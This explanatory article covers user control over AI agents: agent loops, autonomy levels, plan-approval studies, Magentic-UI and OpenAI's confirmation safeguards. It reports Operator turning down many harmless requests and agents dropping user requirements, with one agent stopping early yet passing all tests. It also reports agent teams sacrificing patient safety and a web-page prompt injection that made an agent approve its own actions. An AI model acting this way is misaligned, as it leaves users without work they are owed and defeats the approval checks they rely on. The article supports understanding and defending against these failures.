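# Autonomy and user control in AI agents that act through online tools

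## How an agent turns one request into many actions, and where the user can step in

An AI agent is an AI model that software connects to outside tools and runs in a loop, so it can act as well as answer. The model is usually a large language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent splits it into steps and carries them out through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. The connecting software, called the harness, lists the available tools for the model, runs the ones the model selects and returns the results.

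Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no accepted definition of "agent", a word computer scientists have used in different senses since the 1970s. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic's wording comes closer to explaining why user control is difficult. In ordinary software, a programmer fixes the order of the steps before anyone runs it, but in an agent the model picks each step as it works, and the user sees the sequence as it unfolds or once it is over. How much control the user keeps and who is responsible for the result depend heavily on how this process works.

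### The loop

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of their agent loops, and the accounts agree on the essentials. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the one behind Claude Code.

The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do one thing, such as open a page, run a command or send an email. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests in a program.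 The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests, which now pass, and reports success.

A task therefore counts as done when the model stops calling tools. Unless a developer adds a separate check, nothing outside the model confirms that the user got what they wanted. The model also controls whether the user is asked anything, unless the harness forces a pause. It can end its turn with a question instead of a report or, in Anthropic's kit, call a tool that puts a question to the user.

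The loop can also run for a long time. According to Bolin, a single turn may include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of rounds or their cost, though developers can set both limits. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) treats a missing limit as a defect in itself, because a loop without an effective limit can keep triggering model and tool calls indefinitely.

The model has a maximum input length, so when a long run pushes the conversation past a threshold, Codex replaces the record of it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. After that, a restriction the user typed an hour earlier reaches the model only to the extent that the shorter version preserves it.

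### One request, twelve tool calls

Suppose someone types, "Book my travel to the Lisbon conference in May, keep it under €900, and let the team know." The table shows an invented but plausible run. A real agent might need six calls or sixty, since every click on an airline's website can count as one.

| | Tool call | Can the user undo it? | Spends money? | Reaches other people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
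| 1 | Read the user's calendar for May | Nothing to undo | No | No |
| 2 | Open the conference website for the venue and times | Nothing to undo | No | No |
| 3 | Search for flights, cheapest first | Nothing to undo | No | No |
| 4 | Search for hotels near the venue | Nothing to undo | No | No |
| 5 | Read guest reviews of three hotels | Nothing to undo | No | No |
| 6 | Enter the user's name, birth date and passport number on the airline's site | No, the airline now has them | No | Yes, the airline |
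| 7 | Buy the flight for €410 | Only on the fare's refund terms | Yes | Yes, the airline |
| 8 | Reserve and pay for the hotel, €390 | Yes, until the free-cancellation deadline | Yes | Yes, the hotel |
| 9 | Save both receipts to a folder | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | Add the trip to the user's own calendar | Yes | No | No |
| 11 | Draft an email to the team | Yes | No | No |
| 12 | Send the email | No | No | Yes, every recipient |

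The model then writes a closing message, something like "Travel booked for €800, team informed", and the loop ends.

Most of these calls are harmless if they go wrong. The exceptions are consequential actions, meaning actions that change the world outside the conversation and are hard or impossible to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction as the last two rows of the table. It treats drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible, and it calls for stricter safeguards on irreversible actions. Reversibility can also change with time. The hotel booking, for example, is easy to cancel on Monday but may be impossible to cancel by Friday.

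The harmless calls still affect the consequential ones. Because the agent sorted flights by price, a €470 flight that lands at a reasonable hour may not have made the shortlist. A user who gets a chance to confirm the purchase can check the chosen flight's date and price, but can't see the flights the search left out.

### Decisions the user never stated

Splitting a request into smaller steps for an agent to carry out is called task decomposition. Heavy users of agents often do some of it themselves. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who work with coding agents, and several described breaking a job into small pieces so that the agent would have fewer unstated details to fill in. One had found from experience that an agent working unsupervised will make an important technical decision in one part of a project,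 lose track of it, and make a different one hours later.

When the agent splits up the task, it also has to decide whatever the request leaves open. Does the €900 include meals and the train from the airport? Is a non-refundable fare acceptable if it saves €60? Should the traveller arrive the night before and pay for an extra night, or get up at four? Is "the team" the six people on the project or the sixty on the department's mailing list, and should they see the price? The agent can't finish without settling all of these questions, if only by default. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish decomposition, which only divides up the work, from delegation, which also hands over authority and responsibility. The person who typed one sentence about Lisbon has handed over authority on refund terms, probably without noticing. If the agent then starts a subagent, a second agent that it instructs to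 handle the hotel, the subagent works from the first agent's version of the request, so a small misreading can pass from one agent to the next.

Writing better requests helps only up to a point. People typically can't say in advance everything that might matter to them, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) puts it, and what they omit is often what seems too obvious to mention. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the literature and writes reports. They compared the first and final versions of the researchers' questions, and in 176 of 203 pairs (87%) the final version added information. The pairs came only from conversations in which the researcher had rephrased the question, so this rate can't be applied to requests in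 general. The kinds of information omitted are probably more typical of other requests: the scope of the question, the precise technical term, and the user's preferences about the answer.

Wen and colleagues then stripped such details from benchmark questions and gave the altered questions to three research agents. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. Their answers fitted the original questions less well, but the cited sources supported their claims about as often as before, so the user receives a well-documented answer to a slightly different question.

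Agents handle unstated restrictions worse than unstated details. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of model and harness on 48 computer tasks, each written in one complete version and six incomplete ones, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the request was complete, agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and stayed within the restrictions in 98.7%. When the request left out a restriction, they finished the task in 77.5% of runs but stayed within that restriction in only 4.7%, and no run did both.

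The 4.7% compliance rate mostly measures how easily an unstated wish is violated, because an agent can't obey a rule that nobody gave it and the researchers had deliberately supplied tools that led outside the restrictions. The runs in which the restriction was present but ambiguous are a fairer test of the agents. Compliance there was 46.6%, and agents still seldom asked what the user meant. When the request left out what the user wanted to end up with, completion fell to 13.8%, partly because agents stopped to ask. A missing goal tends to be easier to notice than a missing restriction, because the work goes smoothly without the restriction. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to every question the agents did ask would have raised compliance in the missing-restriction runs only from 4.7% to 9.4%.

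Text written by a stranger may determine some of the agent's decisions during a run. In the Lisbon example, the agent reads hotel reviews, which anyone can write. Prompt injection is text that someone plants in a page, email or file to make an agent follow their instructions instead of its user's. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it similarly. Elsewhere, OpenAI gives the example of a holiday search in which the hostile instructions are in a comment on a listing or in a review. Such a review might contain instructions for booking assistants to reserve through a particular link and enter the card details there.

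The weakness comes from the loop itself, because the harness adds the review to the same record that holds the user's request, and the model reads both as text. Current language models enforce no security boundary inside the prompt, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. Harnesses label entries by origin, which helps, but they rely on the model to respect the labels.

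### How small departures add up

Let *p* be the probability that a single step departs from what the user wanted: a wrong date, a wrong recipient, a fare the user would have refused. If the agent takes *n* steps and departures are independent of one another, the chance that every step goes as the user wished is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one does not is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 2% and *n* at 40, this comes to 55%. For the twelve calls of the Lisbon trip it is 22%, and for a run of 200 calls it is 98%. If a check before every step catches and corrects 90% of departures, the rate per step drops from 2% to 0.2%, and the figure for 40 steps drops to about 8%. Without checks, the agent would have to depart on no more than about one step in 780 to bring the figure for 40 steps down to 5%.

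These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured a general *p* of 2%, and the true value surely differs between reading a calendar and choosing a fare. The calculation also assumes that departures are independent, which is probably false. With the average rate still at 2% per step, the share of 40-step runs that go wrong could be anywhere from 2% to 80%, and real agents fall somewhere between. It is 2% if departures always come together, because the agent misreads the destination at the start and every step is wrong as a result. It is 80% if no run ever contains more than one departure.

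The 90% figure is equally doubtful. If the check is a person, approval fatigue (the decline in attention when people approve many actions in a row) will lower it. If the check is a second model, it may lack the same facts as the first, since nobody told either of them about refundable fares. The formula also gives a duplicate calendar entry the same weight as a misdirected email, counting each as one departure. A user with limited attention would do better to focus on the passport details, the two payments and the email than to check all twelve calls equally.

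### Where the user can step in

Before the agent starts, the user or the developer can limit what it can reach. For the Lisbon trip, this might mean a payment card with a €900 ceiling and an address book that holds only the project team. Anthropic lets developers approve some tools in advance, block others and require permission for the rest. The harness or the outside service enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model's judgement. But they are crude, because a card limit stops a €1,200 flight and lets through a €410 flight on the wrong day. They also may not cover every tool. Bolin points out that the sandbox in Codex, a closed-off area with restricted access to files and the network, covers only the tool that runs commands. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to supply their own protection.

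The user can also approve a plan, such as "find a flight, choose a hotel near the venue, book both, email the team." Reading the plan is quick, and it would reveal that the agent was planning for the wrong city. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a particular call. For example, the user could not tell from "email the team" that the agent would later use the wrong mailing list.

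Confirming single actions lets the user check those details. The agent or the harness pauses before a purchase to show the flight, date and price, or before an email to show the recipients. If the agent asks only after taking an irreversible step, the user gets what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls a notification rather than control. When the user refuses a call, the harness passes the refusal to the model as the result of that call, and Anthropic says the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. Refusing one hotel booking therefore blocks that booking but doesn't necessarily stop the agent from trying to book another hotel.

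A user can interrupt an agent while it works, but only if they are watching, and the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggests that few are. The developers in the study rarely monitored agents live, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. Those who did step in found it frustrating. One said that giving the agent the right context midway didn't get it back on track, so it was more practical to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Starting again is tolerable with code, but if the agent has already paid for a flight, it could mean buying a second one.

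Finally, the user can review the record afterwards and undo what can still be undone. The developers discussed this form of oversight most, and it suits their work because they can usually reject a change before anyone relies on it. Less can be undone when an agent makes payments and sends email. The user can delete the calendar entry, cancel the hotel in time and perhaps recover part of the fare, but can't take back an email that sixty colleagues have already read.

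Dhanorkar and colleagues group what the developers they interviewed do into four forms of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. These forms closely match the points above, except that the researchers don't treat single-action confirmation as a separate form. The match only partly confirms the scheme. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own large technology company, and the interviews date from mid-2025. The interviewers also asked explicitly about the time before, during and after a run, so the answers were likely to fall into that order.

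*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty documented some way to pause or stop the agent. Four agents that run by themselves documented none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Ten gave users a detailed trace of the agent's actions. The researchers did not test the products, so some may have stop controls they don't document, and the documented controls may work badly.

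### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales from a ten-level one for remote-controlled undersea work to the levels now used for self-driving cars. For AI agents, it adopts the five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. The user's role determines the level. The paper illustrates all five levels with the same model, tools and request, which is for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The Lisbon trip can serve as the example here instead.

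At Level 1, the user is the operator, who plans the trip and books it. The agent helps when asked, such as by suggesting a search or summarising reviews, and makes no choices that depend on the user's preferences.

At Level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work with the agent. The user might pick the flight while the agent looks for a hotel, and can edit what the agent has done or take over at any time.

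At Level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work but asks the user for preferences and expertise, such as whether they would rather arrive the evening before. The user can request changes but may not be able to take over directly.

At Level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent consults them only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to take a consequential action. For example, the agent chooses a flight, then asks the user to approve or reject it.

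Level 5, the user as observer. The agent does everything. The user can read the log and press an emergency off switch.

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks questions at both. At level 3 it asks open questions whose answers shape the work, while at level 4 it has already decided and asks for confirmation. Feng and colleagues therefore worry that users at level 4 may approve without thinking. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes. They allow for exceptions, such as a sealed environment where mistakes can't reach the outside world, or material so complex that a user's involvement would make the result worse.

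They also separate autonomy from agency, which many writers use as synonyms. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and it depends largely on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day unsupervised. An agent that has the user's card, passport number and mailbox but asks before every step has a lot of agency and little autonomy. Developers can therefore adjust the two separately, by taking a tool away or by leaving the tool and adding a pause.

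Feng and colleagues argue more broadly that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. This seems right as a statement about what developers are free to choose. A better model does not by itself require anyone to give the user less say.

Autonomy is harder to separate from capability in the details. A level 4 agent has to recognise a consequential action in order to pause before it. That recognition is a capability, and the paper lists it as an unsolved problem. Fixed rules in the harness, such as a pause before every payment, avoid the need for it but miss whatever the rules didn't anticipate. The paper's proposed test for assigning levels, which would support the autonomy certificates it also suggests, has a similar difficulty. An evaluator runs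 the agent alone, then adds user involvement until the agent passes a set threshold. The least involvement that suffices determines the level. With a better model, the agent will need less help and so score a higher level, even though the developer has changed nothing about when it asks the user. The test seems to measure how much autonomy an agent could sustain rather than how much its design gives it.

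Existing products support the claim about design better than the test does. Staufer and colleagues, whose group includes Feng, placed ordinary chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents often ran at levels 3 to 5 once a company had deployed them. ChatGPT agent and Perplexity's Comet can both act on websites for a user. At the time of the index, ChatGPT agent needed the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Comet went ahead by itself once the user had started it. ChatGPT agent also ranged from level 2 to level 4, and its chat interface also took simple questions, so a user could not always tell beforehand which request would trigger actions in the outside world.

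## Approving the plan before the work starts: the plan-then-execute experiment and Magentic-UI

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have a plan mode, where they show the user a plan and wait for approval before acting. This gives users real control only if they notice problems in the plan and the agent then follows the approved plan.

### The plan-then-execute experiment

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both conditions with 248 people. Each participant did six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already dated. The tasks were simulated, so no real money moved. In a pilot, people had rated three of the tasks as riskier (exchanging currency, repaying a credit card, booking a TV repair) and three as less risky (setting alarms, booking flights, planning a week in Japan).

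The agent wrote a numbered plan, and the software then turned each main step into a single action. About half the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps, while the rest had to use the plan unchanged. Separately, about half could check each action before it ran and approve it, give feedback or choose another action themselves. These two conditions together produced four groups of about 60 people. The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the agent's actions produced the right result.

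The table shows the share of the fully automatic group who trusted each plan, and compares that group's results with those of the group that could both edit and check.

| Task | Flaw in the original plan | Trusted the plan | Right result, fully automatic | Right result, user edits and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 79% | 78% | 75% |
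| Book a TV repair | A last step that matched no available action | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | None | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book return flights | None | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% | 22% |

Averaged over the six tasks, the fully automatic group got the right result 54% of the time and the most involved group 56%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Editing improved the currency plan but damaged plans that were already right. The alarm plan started with a perfect score of 5 and averaged 4.3 and 4.8 in the two groups that could edit it. Checking actions during the work helped somewhat more, though the gain was clear only for the Japan trip. Taking part also took mental effort and lowered people's confidence.

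### Why a flawed plan wins trust

The currency task shows most clearly how a bad plan gets approved. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan listed both transactions in order, with the right amounts, under one main step. The software allowed only one action per main step, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Anyone who compared the plan with the request would have found nothing missing. The tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but to apply it, participants had to think about how the software would execute the plan.

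This probably applies well beyond one awkward rule. A language model writes the plan from the request, so the plan will usually cover the request and read well, and a user can check both quickly. The serious faults tend to be in the plan's assumptions about the software, the account or the world, and a numbered list of steps doesn't show them.

He and colleagues also measured "calibrated trust", which counted participants as right if they trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted any other plan. All four groups averaged 50% or 51%. Since three of the six original plans had flaws, someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored 50%. The measure is rough because it counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, although that plan usually worked, and trust in the Japan plan as correct, although the agent nearly always chose the wrong route. The currency plan is better evidence,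 because it failed every time and 89% still trusted it.

Some prompts make people read plans more critically. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's unstated assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental load. Participants nevertheless found "what if" questions about changing a step more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would have picked the less effective one.

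### Magentic-UI

Microsoft's research system Magentic-UI combines plan approval with several later checks. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a lead agent, called the orchestrator, that drafts a plan and gives the steps to other agents, which browse, write code or handle files. If the request seems unclear, the orchestrator asks a question first. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a chat, and work starts only when they accept the plan. The researchers call this co-planning. If the plan stops working midway, the orchestrator drafts another, which the user must also approve.

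While the agent works, the user can pause it, take over its browser and then hand control back, for example after picking a different seat on a shuttle bus. The orchestrator can also hand a step to the user, such as a test that blocks automated visitors, but it is instructed to try the other agents first.

The system also has action guards, which pause it before actions that may be irreversible. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval and scrolling never does. A click could open a menu or make a payment, so a second model judges whether each click needs approval.

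To test how much user involvement helps, Mozannar and colleagues had language models play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require browsing, reading files or writing code. Magentic-UI alone answered 30.3% correctly. Its accuracy rose to 42.6% when a stronger model played the user, and to 51.9% when the user ran on the same model as Magentic-UI but had notes on each task, including a human-written plan for solving it. Magentic-UI asked the user with notes for help in only 10% of tasks.

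The gain seems large for so little user attention, but the test favors the system. When Magentic-UI produced no answer, the simulated user supplied one. This happened in 18% of tasks in the version with notes, and the notes often contained the answer, so part of the gain may come from the simulated user answering the questions itself. The test also didn't separate the effect of feedback on the plan from that of help during the work. The most plausible conclusion is that a reviewer who already knows how to do the task can improve a plan. Participants in the plan-then-execute study, by contrast, had little information beyond the request.

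Real users found it harder. Twelve people, all with some experience of agents, tried the system, and many edited plans to add their own preferences. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the errors in what appear to be the same sessions. Participants and the agent together got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten, and a comparison of aquarium ticket prices wrong in ten of twelve. One participant noticed that the agent was taking the aquarium's prices from an unofficial site, but decided to trust it anyway.

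Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In another small study, of twelve people, participants found errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old interface. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

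Magentic-UI's security tests showed that approval also fails to protect the user if the agent can reach the approval button. When the researchers turned the system's protections off, text planted on a web page got the agent to log in to Magentic-UI's own interface and approve its own actions. With the protections on, none of 24 hostile scenarios succeeded.

### Plan review with 2026 models

*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) studied plan review with much stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one in their agent's ordinary plan mode and one in the researchers' own tool, also called Waypoint. The tool marks the assumptions in a plan, shows the evidence for each and lets the reviewer comment on any passage. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without human help.

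The biggest change since the earlier experiment is that agents are more capable. All 32 programs passed every test of the required behaviour, as did another 16 that agents wrote without a plan. In the plan-then-execute study, the lowest-quality plans led to the right result only 1.8% of the time. For clearly specified coding jobs like these two, the user may no longer need to review a plan to get working software. Review is now more useful for adding things the request left out, as when one developer asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with a countdown.

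People's reading habits seem to have changed less. Seven of the 32 sessions had no comments or requests. In separate interviews with ten software practitioners, six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or passing straight through them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Users of Claude Code, however, reject 39% of plans, a figure discussed in a later section.

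Waypoint lengthened the average round of review and revision from 8 minutes to 18. Developers' average willingness to let the agent proceed by itself rose from 3.4 to 3.9 on a five-point scale. Their scores on a short comprehension quiz did not differ significantly. The quiz had only three questions and 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement, but the Magentic-UI researchers had also found that a better display raised confidence more than accuracy.

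Felder and colleagues also checked whether agents followed the requirements that developers had added to the accepted plans. Agents followed 31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. Developers added different kinds of requirement in the two tools, so the gap isn't a clean measure of Waypoint's effect. Six of the seven requirements that agents dropped from the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages, and a user could easily overlook their absence in the finished product. One agent stopped after the server side, leaving out the web and mobile changes in its plan, and still passed all the tests.

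### What an approved plan leaves open

An agent writes its plan before it has opened most of the pages and files it will work with, so the plan can't include what the agent will find there. The flight plan in the study by He and colleagues received the top grade, but it had only a placeholder for the flight number and no airline, departure time or price, because the agent hadn't searched yet. Approving it meant approving a search and whatever purchase resulted. The request also mentioned an important meeting next Wednesday but asked for flights out and back tomorrow, which a human assistant would probably have questioned.

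The Japan plan went wrong after approval, at the step where the agent was supposed to ask the user to choose a route. The fully automatic runs had no user to ask, so the agent chose a route itself, usually the wrong one, and then booked hotels to match. Across the experiment, 717 plans had a perfect grade, but 235 of them (33%) still ended in a wrong result. In about half of those failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as which itinerary to select. Current models would surely do better, but even a perfect model can't include a price in the plan before looking it up.

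Mozannar and colleagues also often saw agents take more actions within a step than its description implied. An agent could change its approach during a step without going back to the orchestrator. A user who approved "find a suitable hotel" might not expect the agent to create an account with the booking site.

Facts can also change after approval. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a message that is still waiting to be sent when the recipient's contact details change. In one test in *EnvOS* (2026), information changed without notice partway through a task. Claude Opus 5 passed none of ten runs when it didn't see the information again, and all ten when a review step displayed the current version. The sample is small, but the review just before the final action made a clear difference, even for a strong model.

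Plan approval therefore works reasonably well for settling the scope of a task and the user's preferences, but poorly for settling amounts, recipients and targets, which need a check when the agent is about to act. Users seem to accept such checks up to a point. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, because one early error can force a restart. But in posts about OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found that users objected when the agent asked about a step they had already approved. A sensible compromise would be for the agent to ask again only when an action goes beyond what the plan specified. If the user approved "pay the Hotel Central €390", the agent could pay without asking again, but "pay for a hotel" would still require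 confirmation.

### When the work passes to other agents

Plan approval becomes even weaker when the agent hands steps to subagents, which work from the agent's version of the user's request. A subagent may also call a tool with credentials that identify the software but not the user. The outside service can then confirm that the call came from a legitimate system, but not that the user wanted it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem.

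In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent starts without the earlier conversation. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) therefore advises stating in every instruction which tools and actions the subagent may use, and when it should stop and report uncertainty. Even an accurate instruction can mislead. If the agent booking the Lisbon trip starts one subagent for the flight and another for the hotel, and tells each to stay under €900, both can obey and together spend almost €1,800.

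*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each subagent narrower permissions than the agent above it, and checking authorisation at every privileged action instead of once at the start. It also warns that subagents can keep running after someone stops the agent that launched them. Some products now run automated checks at the handoff between agents (covered in a later section).

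A restriction can also fail when every agent receives it but none treats it as its job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided each job into eight parts, and the coders couldn't message one another. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

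The researchers had made these goals incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. That comes to $108,000, which is more than the cost limit of $100,000 for all 100 patients. The agents had to choose which goal to compromise, and teams tended to sacrifice more safety than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams' share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. In a second job, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation while attracting views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on another job, is therefore weak evidence of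 how a team will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Teams less often tested the finished program on real data, discovered that it would harm patients, or tried to fix the harm they found. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation fitted the recommender less well, because the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap there with only one model. The evidence also depends on labels that another model assigned from the transcripts. That model had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels even though it was instructed to quote evidence for each one.

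A user who had approved the manager's plan would have seen eight sensible parts and could easily have overlooked that nobody was responsible for testing the whole. The most reliable remedy filled that gap by having the manager write a safety specification for the whole team and make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis job, this brought teams back to the single agent's level with every model. On the recommender, it came close with every model except Claude Opus 4.6, where teams still fell 8 points short. Group chat helped a little with some models. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A similar arrangement, with an independent ethics lead, also worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals.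 All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

The remedy reduces user control because the safety lead may change work outside its own part. Users usually want agents to stay within their assignments, and the researchers call that behaviour sensible. A narrower version might suit ordinary errands better. For the Lisbon trip, one agent could keep the user's original request and a running total, and check each booking against both before a subagent pays. It would need the power to block a payment, but not to make one.

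## Agents that ask before acting: OpenAI's Operator, ChatGPT agent and dots

Approving a plan doesn't settle amounts, recipients and targets, so the user needs to check again just before the agent acts. OpenAI has built its consumer agents around this check since January 2025, when it released Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser. ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025, adding a terminal for running code and access to services such as Google Drive. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that keep working after the user has closed the chat. All three are meant to pause before consequential actions, but OpenAI has changed how it gets them to do so, and its own tests show how often they fail to pause.

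### When Operator paused and when it refused

Operator worked from screenshots, moving a cursor and typing as a person would. To decide where Operator should stop, OpenAI separated tasks (what the user wants) from actions (the steps that get there). OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives the example of buying shoes, which includes searching, going to the checkout page and completing the purchase. OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it, then assigned safeguards to the risky ones. Operator had to ask before it paid for something, sent an email or deleted a calendar event. It had to refuse some tasks, such as buying or selling shares.

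The model itself had to recognise a risky action and stop. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells Operator to delete every email under a Gmail label. Operator selects the emails and asks for confirmation before deleting them. No fixed rule could list every button that spends money on every website, but a trained model will also miss some.

OpenAI also tested Operator without safeguards on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users, and the model made 13 errors. Eight took only minutes to reverse. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. These were ordinary mistakes that a user could have prevented by checking the right detail in time.

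Watch mode was a second safeguard, for websites where a mistake could do more damage, such as email services. Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the work on returning. Once ChatGPT agent had entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, it kept watch mode on for the rest of the run. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists watch mode among the safeguards for cases where the agent fails to ask. It is a weak safeguard because software can detect that someone is present but not that they are following what happens on the screen. It also removes much of the benefit of delegating, since the user has to stay with the task.

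For logins, Operator gave the browser to the user, who typed the password and then returned control. OpenAI called this takeover mode and said that Operator took no screenshots of what the user entered. Takeover mode protected the password, but once the user had logged in to their email, Operator could read and send messages there, so confirmation and watch mode were still needed.

Refusal is the safeguard that depends least on the user's attention. On artificial test cases, Operator refused 94% of high-risk tasks such as banking transactions. ChatGPT agent refused 97% of prohibited financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89% of high-stakes ones such as account transfers. Two versions of Operator had refused 92% and 98% of the high-stakes tasks. The drop is less worrying because ChatGPT agent should still ask for confirmation before making a transfer it fails to refuse. Operator also turned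 down many harmless requests. It accepted only 55% of them on OpenAI's standard test, compared with 90% for the chat model GPT-4o, because OpenAI had tuned it to be especially cautious at first.

### How often the agents asked

OpenAI's main measure of confirmation is recall, the share of cases requiring confirmation in which the agent asked for it. Operator scored 92% on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. ChatGPT agent scored 91.0%, which OpenAI calls an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. ChatGPT agent scored between 99.9% and 100% on critical actions, which were editing permissions (on a shared document, for example), sending high-stakes messages and completing financial transactions.

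OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports what appears to be the same kind of score for newer models working in a browser or on a desktop. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the July 2026 family, scored 0.93 in general and 0.98 on financial transactions.

| Product or model | General | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, at launch | 92% | – | – |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
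| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 98% | 99% |

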